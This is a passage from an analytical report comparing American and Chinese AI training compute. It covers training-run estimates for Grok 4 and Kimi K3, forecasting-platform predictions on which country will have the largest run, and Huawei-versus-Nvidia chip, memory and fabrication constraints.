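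The Kimi K3 estimate depends on a guess about how much data the model was trained on. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each word fragment passes through only part of it. It has 2.8 trillion connections but uses 104 billion at a time, and only those count when calculating training compute. Moonshot has not published the amount of data, so Cunningham uses the 35 trillion word fragments that another Chinese company, Meituan, disclosed for its model LongCat 2.0. The standard formula multiplies six by the number of connections in use and the number of fragments, which gives 6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Cunningham's figure. The result would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with 20 trillion fragments and 3.7 × 10^25 with 60 trillion. Later training stages would add to any of these totals.

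If the estimates for Grok 4 and K3 could each be wrong by a factor of two, the ratio could be from 5 to 80. The two models are also about a year apart. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), so the US lead might be even larger between runs from the same month.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests otherwise, at least for some developers. If a typical Claude model of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, it used at most about four times as much compute as K3. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. Its American rivals may therefore well have used more. The largest American runs probably used between 4 and 20 times as much compute as the largest Chinese ones, and public evidence does not narrow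 that range much further.

China has the hardware for a larger run than K3. At 30% utilization with 16-bit numbers, Horinger alone could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, eight times the K3 estimate. Even if failures and restarts took up more than half of that time, it could still perform three times the K3 estimate. China's largest known runs use far less compute than one of its sites could theoretically support, which suggests that divided ownership and competing uses limit them more than building size does.

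### Training across several sites

A developer with 15–20% of the world's compute could not fit it all into one data center. If the world has about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, Colossus 2 would hold only 3% of them. Developers are therefore learning to train across buildings and campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, each of which includes several campuses.

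Multi-site training would help China more than the United States, because China's sites are smaller. In December 2025 China switched on a research network that links 40 cities by optical fiber. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the data-center contractor Introl, repeats a claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Supporting that claim would take a large training run, because synchronizing a run over such distances is much harder than synchronizing one between neighboring campuses.

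Training one model on chips from different makers is also hard, because the chips use different software, communication systems and number formats. Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has done it. This weakens the case for a pooled national project. According to ChinaTalk's figures, most of the compute that Chinese firms can use is split fairly evenly among Huawei chips, Nvidia chips inside China and chips rented abroad. If China has 15% of the world's compute but can use only a third of it for one run, that run would have 5% of the world total, and the American lead in the AI Futures case would be three- or fourfold rather than 1.5- to twofold.

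American developers face a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Pooling mixed chips would still help China, because experiments and inference could move to other makes of chip, leaving the largest uniform cluster free for the main training run.

A country with fewer chips can also train for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Cunningham estimates that a run the size of K3's would take 81,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips thirty days, or 27,000 of them ninety days. With the longer run, the model would arrive two months later.

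### Training on Chinese chips alone

The largest well-documented training run on Chinese chips is for LongCat 2.0, a model from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. Meituan announced in June 2026 that it had trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time, so Cunningham estimates its training compute at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, accurate only to an order of magnitude.

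Meituan did not name the chip, but it disclosed that each one had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. The chip therefore cannot be one of Huawei's newer ones and is probably the 64-gigabyte Ascend 910B or something similar. If so, the run took about 33 days, and the 50,000 chips performed as much computation as roughly 9,000 H100s would at 40% utilization.

Meituan had to design its training around the hardware. It divided the work among the chips in six different ways and linked machines into tightly connected groups of up to 48, which it credits with a 30% increase in training speed. It also reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. Outsiders cannot check this, but Cunningham finds the account technically consistent. LongCat scores near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on benchmarks, well below the leading models.

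DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is less clear. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company was allocated about 16,000 of them. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its later-stage training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for the initial training of its V4 model. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs. Epoch AI expects them to prefer Nvidia for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

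H100e counts overstate what Chinese chips can do in training. Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the rated speed of an Ascend 950DT, but in Cunningham's model its actual training output is eight to ten times as high, because large Ascend clusters lose more time to communication and failures. The Ascend therefore does only 50–63% as much training per H100e as the GB300. If the pooled Chinese project in the AI Futures case had only Ascends, the American lead would grow from 1.5–2 times to about 2.4–4 times.

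Large runs are still possible despite that penalty. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run the size of K3's in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while the same number of GB300s would need about five days. Including the experiments before the final run, the whole program would take 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 chips at its new site in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode reports that the company intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

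## What have forecasters predicted?

No published group forecast makes China the favorite to have the world's largest training run in any year. Forecasters gave China a 25% chance for 2035, the latest year with a numerical forecast. However, few people made these forecasts, and some of the figures conflict with estimates for models already trained.

### The 2023 question list

In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a long list of questions to improve its models of future AI progress. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes two on this subject, both with three stars, the top rating for importance. One is whether an American, Chinese or European lab will carry out the largest training run in 2026, 2028, 2035 and 2040. The other is how many FLOP the largest run in each region will have used by those dates.

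The list contains no forecasts, and its compilers marked both questions as perhaps impossible to resolve. They suggested paying a forecasting group such as Samotsvety to answer questions of this kind. For other hard cases, they proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would decide the answer using its own judgment.

On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, 32 people answered the question *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained...* (2024). They gave a 90% chance that the government would recognize before 2026 that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, so the forecast was never scored.

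The earliest date on the 2023 list, 2026, has arrived. The largest publicly known training run is still xAI's Grok 4, so the answer for 2026 is an American lab unless someone outside the United States has kept a larger run secret.

### Forecasts from three platforms

Most of the relevant forecasts come from Metaculus. Manifold has a play-money market for 2030, *Will the largest machine learning training run (in FLOP)...*, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative has a forecast for 2027. The table gives the most recent figure for each.

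| Target date | What people forecast | Platform | Participants | Date of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | A model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Not stated | December 2025 | 81% for a US organization, 55% for a non-US one |
| January 2028 | Share of AI computing performance located in the US | Metaculus | 78 | June 2026 | 62.8% |
| January 2028 | Largest share of compute that one organization holds | Metaculus | 85 | September 2025 | 25.4% |
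| January 2030 | FLOP difference between the largest models of non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries | Metaculus | 25 | October 2025 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| End of 2030 | The largest run so far took place in the US | Manifold | 14 | May 2026 | 75% |
| Before 2035 | A run above 10^30 FLOP in China | Manifold | 1 | March 2026 | 34% |
| 2035 | China has the largest AI model | Metaculus | 17 | October 2025 | 25% |

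The 34% is one person's opinion and deserves almost no weight. A training run of 10^30 FLOP would use 2,000 times the compute estimated for Grok 4. If Kimi K3, at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is close to the largest Chinese run of 2026, China's largest runs would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year until the end of 2034 to reach 10^30 FLOP.

### China's chances in 2035

The title of Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024) includes an instruction to resolve "yes" in ambiguous cases. The 25% forecast therefore covers both a clear Chinese lead and any outcome that the judges can't settle. If developers disclose as little in 2035 as they do now, ambiguity could be quite likely, so these forecasters presumably give a clear Chinese lead less than 25%. The other 75% covers the chance that the largest model comes from Europe or the Gulf, as well as from the United States.

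The Metaculus forecast barely changed between January and October 2025, rising from 22% to 25% as the number of forecasters grew from nine to 17. In January, the middle half of the answers ranged from 10% to 40%. The newcomers may have agreed with the others for good reasons, or they may have seen the existing forecast and stayed near it. Their reasons are unknown because the question had only one comment.

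Forecasters have little incentive to work hard on this question, because Metaculus plans to resolve it in January 2037 and anyone who forecasts today will wait a decade to learn how well they did. Questions with nearer deadlines attract more forecasters. For example, 178 people forecast whether the United States and China will formally agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 (they gave it a 7% chance), and 136 answered dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (2023).

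### The American share in 2028 and 2030

The Metaculus forecast for January 2028 has far more participants, and it is surprisingly low. The median was 64.4% in October 2025, with the middle half of the distribution from 53.8% to 77.7%, and had fallen to 62.8% by June 2026. By comparison, Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in early 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026 is 72%.

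A fall that large would require an abrupt change in where chips go. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold in 2027 and the American share starts the year at 72%, the share would end the year at 62.8% only if the United States hosted 57% of the compute added that year, compared with 78% in the first half of 2026. The forecasters may have expected large data centers in the Gulf and Europe to fill up sooner than they have. Some probably also entered a number in 2025 and never updated it.

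Even at this low figure, the United States would be well ahead of China. If other countries keep their current 18%, China would have 19% and the ratio of US to Chinese compute would be 3.3. If China had every chip outside the United States, the ratio would still be 1.7. The lower quartile in October 2025 was above 50%, so forecasters gave at least a 75% chance that the United States would host more than half of the world's AI compute in 2028.

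Manifold's 75% for the end of 2030 is the probability that the largest single training run will have taken place in the United States. An American company that trained its largest model in the United Arab Emirates would count against the United States. The market also resolves "no" if nobody produces credible evidence that the largest run was American. The remaining 25% covers China, every other country, American runs abroad and missing evidence, so China's share must be considerably smaller. But the price comes from 14 traders with a few hundred units of play money at stake, and one determined trader could have moved it a long way. Anyone who thinks 75% is wrong would have to tie up play money until 2031 to profit from correcting it.

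### A gap measured in FLOP

Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)...* (2025) looks like the most useful question, because it is about the size of the gap between the largest models of non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. In July 2025, the median forecast among its 23 forecasters was 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 6.1 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^26.

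Forecasters put 16.6% of their probability below 10^24 FLOP, the lower end of the scale. That range includes both a narrow American lead and a Chinese lead of any size, and the published figures don't show how the 16.6% divides between them. In mid-2025, these forecasters therefore gave at most a 16.6% chance that an authoritarian country would have the largest model at the start of 2030. The chance they gave China could be slightly lower, because a model from another authoritarian country would count too.

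Forecasters gave an 11.3% chance that the gap will exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the top of the scale. The gap is already nearly that large. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and Kimi K3 about 2.4 × 10^25, a difference of 4.8 × 10^26, which is eleven times the most recent median forecast. Three years remain, and if Chinese runs stayed the same size, an American run 5% larger than Grok 4 would raise the gap above the top of the scale.

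Read literally, the October median of 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP implies near parity. Grok 4 already exists, so the largest model of 2030 will be at least as large. If the two sides' largest models differ by 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the smaller one must have been trained with at least 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute ratio would then be at most 1.09, and the log ratio at most 0.04.

The forecasters probably did not mean this. If the same difference represented a fivefold lead, the largest model of 2030 would be about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4. Numbers of that size made sense in the era of GPT-4, which another Metaculus question implicitly puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, released in February 2025, a few weeks after Metaculus opened the question about the gap. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 models would exceed that threshold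 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most likely, the forecasters were thinking of the models they knew and did not account for five years of growth.

The median is also unstable. It rose about 60% between September and October 2025, from 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25, while the number of forecasters went from 24 to 25.

### Forecasts that events have begun to test

Three other forecasts had Chinese developers reaching certain thresholds by now or soon. So far, all three look too optimistic about China.

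Between June 2023 and January 2025, 14 people on Metaculus forecast how many months a Chinese developer would need to match the first Western model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Their median was 11.6 months, and they gave a 25% chance that it would take more than 16. If Grok 3 was the first Western model to reach that threshold, more than 21 months have passed since then. The Chinese model Kimi K3 used an estimated quarter of that training compute. A Chinese company may have done a larger run without publishing the details, but public evidence suggests that the delay is already longer than the forecasters thought likely.

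Traders on Manifold made a similar bet about runs located in China. In April 2026, with about nine months left, they put the chance that someone would train a model with 10^26 FLOP in China at roughly 80–86%. A trading bot bet against this, partly because Chinese labs increasingly train on Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia, and those runs would not count. The bot's comment used outdated information when it named DeepSeek V3 as the largest known Chinese run, but its case against the traders' estimate looks sound.

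The RAND question has a higher threshold, 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. In December 2025, the consensus forecast was an 81% chance that an American organization would reach it and a 55% chance that a non-American one would, and both can happen. The threshold is twice the compute of Grok 4 and about forty times that of K3. The 55% covers all countries other than the United States, but few developers outside the United States and China have hardware on that scale, so most of it must reflect the chance that a Chinese organization reaches the threshold.

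These two percentages give a little information about who would be ahead. They imply at least a 26% chance (81 minus 55) that only an American organization passes the threshold, and at most a 19% chance (100 minus 81) that only a foreign one does. If both pass it, the forecasts don't indicate which run would be larger.

Forecasters did well on whether China would have a competitive AI lab, but they overestimated how much compute its labs would use. On Metaculus, 136 people forecast whether China would have a frontier AI lab before 2026. They gave it an 83% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question "yes" in May 2024.

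### Modelled shares of world compute

Several groups have based their forecasts on chip production and data-center plans instead of polls. They generally predict that the United States will have about five times as much compute as China until around 2030.

| Forecast | Year | US share | China's share | Compute ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 2027 | 75% | 15% | 5 | 0.70 |
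| AI Futures Project's update, as Europe 2031 reported it in 2026 | 2026 | 87% | 11% | 7.9 | 0.90 |
| The same update | About 2030 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| Europe 2031, in gigawatts | 2031 | Just under 70% | 15% | 4.6 | 0.66 |

In its 2025 essay, the AI Futures Project made its forecast for the years after 2027 depend on how strictly export controls are enforced. It predicted that a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing in 2030 if enforcement was lax, but that a strong lead would last to 2035 and beyond if enforcement was strict. The group did not assign probabilities to the two cases.

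In the lax case, the essay's "lead" makes more sense as the gap between the leading projects than as the fivefold gap in national compute. The essay puts the gap between projects at only 1.5- to twofold in 2027, after China pools its chips. To close that gap by 2030, the Chinese project would have to grow 14–26% faster a year. To close the fivefold national gap in the same three years, China's stock would have to grow 1.7 times as fast as America's every year. The forecast of near parity therefore depends heavily on a pooling of Chinese compute that has not visibly begun.

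The group's newer figures are less favorable to China, with the American lead falling from about eightfold in 2026 to fivefold at the end of the decade. This means China's stock would grow about 11% faster than America's each year, and at that pace China would overtake the United States around 2046. To do so in 2035, China's stock would have to grow almost 40% faster than America's every year from 2030 on. These dates are only extrapolations from the group's shares, and a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking would invalidate them.

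Europe 2031 adopts the AI Futures Project's forecast for China but argues that the project leaves too little compute for everyone else. It gives Europe about 5% of world compute in 2031 and other regions about 11%, mostly by reducing the American share. China's compute would grow roughly sixteenfold from the beginning of 2026, to about 56 gigawatts, but the United States would still have more than four times as much. In H100e, the American lead would be about elevenfold if Chinese chips stayed as far behind in power efficiency as they are today.

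In the model, growth in the world's compute also slows from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, which would make an existing lead harder to overturn. At that rate, new chips make up only a fifth of the total at the end of the year. If China started with 15% of the world's compute and received half of all the new chips, it would finish the year with 22%.

Forecasts for the leading developers differ more. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicted that the largest two or three American companies would each use 15–20% of world compute by the end of 2027, while China's share stayed at about 12%. The Metaculus median for the largest single holder is higher, at 25.4%, but it may refer to compute owned rather than used. Google already owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so in that case the forecast could come true without any change by 2028.

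### Forecasts with China ahead, or close

The investor itsericding forecasts in *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand* that Chinese demand for AI compute will pass American demand by 2029 and reach 53% of the world total in 2030, up from 6% in the second quarter of 2025. In this forecast, Chinese demand grows 150% a year and American demand grows 60%.

Very little of this is about training. The author expects image and video generation to exceed half of all demand around the end of 2026, and expects more than three quarters of video demand to be rendering work, which today runs on people's own devices. A country could lead in this kind of demand without having a large training cluster.

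The starting figures are also doubtful. The forecast puts all AI demand in 2025 at 1.21 × 10^28 FLOP. The 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of that year could perform that much computation in about 200 days, at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers. The forecast also puts China at 30% of world demand in 2026, when the country hosts about 10% of AI compute. Demand can exceed supply for a while, but actual use can't exceed what the available chips can perform.

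Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering predicts something closer to parity. In *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, Li (2026) reports that Wu told a conference in September 2026 that China would have 30% of global computing capacity by 2030, up from 21% now. The United States has 46% today, or 2.2 times as much as China. If China's nine extra points came entirely from the United States, the United States would have 1.2 times as much as China in 2030, and China would pass it around 2032 if the trend continued. If they came from other countries, the United States would still have 1.5 times as much as China in 2030.

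Wu's current shares are far from the 72% and 10% that Epoch AI estimates for AI compute, so they probably include a lot of ordinary computing. They are of little use for judging who can do the largest training run. Epoch AI's model predicts the opposite trend for new Chinese chips, with Huawei producing less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 without foreign memory.

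### Expert judgments and the years after 2035

No expert panel seems to have published a probability for which country will do the largest training run. The closest substitutes are judgments about AI leadership in general. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future (2025) thought China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030, China's official target date, and compute was one of several factors they considered. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, has used two scenarios for 2028 to argue about what export controls could achieve. In one, the United States defends its advantage in compute, and in the other, China catches up or overtakes it.

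There are almost no forecasts beyond 2035. *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, recommends rather than predicts a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. In June 2026, 31 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a US-China AI treaty at 12% by 2030, 36% by 2035 and 45% by 2040. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, both countries might train up to the cap, and the 2035 question could end in the kind of ambiguity that counts as a "yes" for China.

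One long-range group forecast on the same site does put China ahead, but in economic output. Its 139 forecasters expect China's economy to be 1.17 times the size of the American economy in 2050. They are eight times the number who have forecast which country will have the largest model in 2035.

### Testing "the US first, China later"

In group forecasts for the 2020s, forecasters expect the United States to host most of the world's AI compute in 2028, and they put the chance of an authoritarian lead at the start of 2030 at no more than 16.6%.

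The second half has much less support. China's chance for 2035 is 25%, even with ambiguous cases counted in its favor. A forecaster who accepted these numbers would expect the US to lead first and China probably not to lead by 2035. The increase from at most 16.6% to 25% is weak evidence that China's chances rise over time, because the first figure includes small American leads, the second includes unclear outcomes, and the groups behind them had 23 and 17 members.

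Among the modellers, the AI Futures Project comes closest to endorsing the phrase. It agrees that China "will be in a strong position" if AI progresses more slowly than the group expects and the decisive years fall in the 2030s, but it doesn't say when China would overtake the United States. Calling China the favorite at some later date would require a numerical forecast for 2040, the last year on the 2023 list, and no group has published one.

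## Why is the United States expected to lead through the late 2020s?

The main reason to expect an American lead in the late 2020s is chip supply. A company designs an AI chip, one factory makes the processor, another makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. Engineers then link thousands of finished chips and write the software that runs them. China is behind at nearly every stage, and the shortfalls compound.

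### Design

American firms can buy chips from several designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, peaks at 2 quadrillion, about a seventh as many. In the 8-bit operations used to define the H100e, the Ascend is half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei's chips about four years behind.

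The gap is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend with faster memory. At those prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the 950DT. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the assumed $20,000 doesn't include that increase, the ratio would be 5.4.

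Huawei's designers also have to work around the limits of Chinese factories. The previous chip, the 910C, had two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950's dies are about 400 square millimeters each. The 950 is also slower on paper than the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggests that the drop in speed may mean Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful AI chips in large numbers.

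### Fabrication and yield

Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, and China's SMIC makes Huawei's. The densest chips need EUV lithography, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore uses older machines and prints each of the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs.

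SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Both manufacturers will improve, but Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last through 2030, because China probably won't have its own EUV machines before then.

SMIC also throws away more of what it prints. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that fewer than 50% of its dies worked at the 7-nanometer level, compared with 90% at TSMC. This fraction, the yield, falls exponentially as dies get larger:

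yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the die)

In Epoch AI's example, a 137-square-millimeter phone processor has a yield of 70%, while an 800-square-millimeter die with the same defect density has a yield of only 12%. By the same formula, the yield would be 18% for dies the size of the 910C's and 35% for dies the size of the 950's, so the 950's smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon per wafer. Real yields for AI chips are probably higher, since designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest.

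### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies mounted beside the processor, so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. The leading suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026.

The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by the time the rules took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining share of that stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT.

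*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. It forecasts 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, which would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% to 12%. But it estimates that only about 25% of this memory will work, based on yields of 35% for making the memory dies and 70% for stacking and packaging them. Dies crack and warp when CXMT stacks them, and the taller stacks that newer chips need are even harder to make.

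CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Ordinary memory is currently more profitable, and a wafer yields more than three times as much of it. The company's IPO prospectus sets out 29.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) of investment without mentioning HBM. The forecast of 100,000 wafers already accounts for government pressure on CXMT to make more HBM.

Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relays a more optimistic Korean press report that CXMT is converting about 20% of its memory output to HBM, a share Epoch AI does not expect until 2028. With a total of 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, that would mean 70,000 for HBM, more than twice the estimate above. This is hard to reconcile with Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, which found in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume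 yet. Huawei ships chips with HBM it designed itself but has not said who manufactures that memory.

### Packaging and linked systems

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Huawei's plans rely heavily on this skill. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists Huawei's original roadmap, in which chip speed quadruples between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, planned for 2028. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

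TSMC is enlarging its chip packages from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Larger packages have more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more silicon.

Huawei is most competitive in linking chips together. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips, while Huawei already sells one that connects 384 and plans to ship the SuperPoD, which connects 8,192, at the end of 2026. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has delivered more than 1,000 of its smaller linked systems and that its largest clusters can hold up to a million processors. Li's *Huawei Connect 2026* (2026) describes a system that Huawei intends for training models with up to 10 trillion parameters on the next generation of Ascend chips.

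Many slow chips can in principle do the work of fewer fast ones. According to The Straits Times, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks better packaging, networks and software are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. But Huawei's 8,192-chip system sends data for distant chips through shared connections that can become congested, whereas every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, even when all of them do so at once. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much this congestion slows the system.

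Combining chips into bigger systems also doesn't increase the total number of chips. McGuire calculated that Huawei could make about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027 even under very generous assumptions, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks. One SuperPoD holds as many chips as 114 racks, so Nvidia's advantage in number of chips is only a little over fourfold, before counting how much faster each Nvidia chip is.

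### Software

Developers have used Nvidia's CUDA software for nearly twenty years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and its bugs can stop a training run. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

This gap could close faster than the one in manufacturing. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and Huawei learns what to fix from the problems they run into. The Ascend 950 also supports the style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to move existing code. The developer community is still small. Huawei counts 5,270 active developers a month, according to AsiaOne.

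Because H100e counts leave out software, the comparisons below flatter Huawei.

### Epoch AI's model of Huawei and Nvidia

Epoch AI combined most of these constraints in a model of how much compute each company produces. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarized the model in September. The median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because memory is the bottleneck, the Huawei estimate is based on how many chips each source of memory could supply. The table gives those chip counts, with H100e figures calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

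| Huawei chip, 2026 | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
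| All | | 1.5 million | 0.58 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its chips are nearly seven times as fast on average, so it produces roughly 25 times as much compute.

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. To find out what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI also modeled its output from Chinese HBM alone. The resulting gap is much wider:

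| Yearly output | Huawei (H100e) | Nvidia (H100e) | Nvidia divided by Huawei | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 23 million | About 25 | 1.4 |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 23 million | Nearly 200 | 2.3 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 100 | 2.0 |

If Huawei lost its foreign memory and stopped making chips without HBM, its output would go from almost 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028. Huawei would make about as much compute in 2028 as in 2026, while Nvidia's output would quadruple. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to about 1% over the same period.

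The gap in usable memory shrinks much faster than the gap in compute. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a compute gap of nearly 200-fold. In 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory but gets 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so the compute gap is still about 100-fold. China's progress in memory alone would have cut the compute gap by a factor of 6.6, but Nvidia's faster chips widen it by a factor of 3.3.

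The elevenfold memory gap is consistent with the estimates for CXMT. Epoch AI assumes that in 2028 Nvidia gets 44% of the world's HBM and Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's output. If CXMT has 12% of the world's HBM wafers, Huawei's share is about 8%, so Nvidia gets five or six times as many wafers as Huawei. Lower Chinese yields would account for the remaining factor of two.

The 1% figure is probably too low as a forecast, because some foreign HBM will still reach Huawei. Huawei could also keep making chips with slower memory, although its roadmap doesn't include any after 2026. Another 750,000 next-generation chips of this kind would add about 760,000 H100e in 2028 and bring Huawei's output to a little under 2% of Nvidia's.

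### How uncertain is the model?

At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, Huawei's output reaches 6% of Nvidia's in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output stays below 5% of Nvidia's through 2028. It is therefore much more certain that Nvidia will produce more than Huawei than how much more it will produce.

The estimate for Chinese HBM in 2026 depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned capacity only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut Huawei's estimated 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. They should matter less in 2028, when CXMT's capacity will be growing more slowly in percentage terms.

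The biggest unknown for 2028 is the design of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip. It could be 9 to 18 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 960 with 4-bit numbers. Reports of its memory range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and the median case has 256 gigabytes. A chip with a terabyte would use four times as much scarce HBM, so even if it were nearly twice as fast, Nvidia's chips would provide about half as much total computing power as in the median case, and the gap would be closer to 50-fold.

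McGuire made a similar estimate nine months earlier, projecting that Huawei would make a million chips in 2026 in the median case and two million in the aggressive case. Huawei's output that year would be under 3% of Nvidia's in the median case and about 4% in the aggressive case, falling to 1% and 2% in 2027. The aggressive case assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks it made that many. Analysts had underestimated Huawei's production by half or more, but Nvidia is so far ahead that the relative gap barely changed.

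In a rougher calculation that extends to 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times as large as Huawei's.

### Spending on chips and data centers

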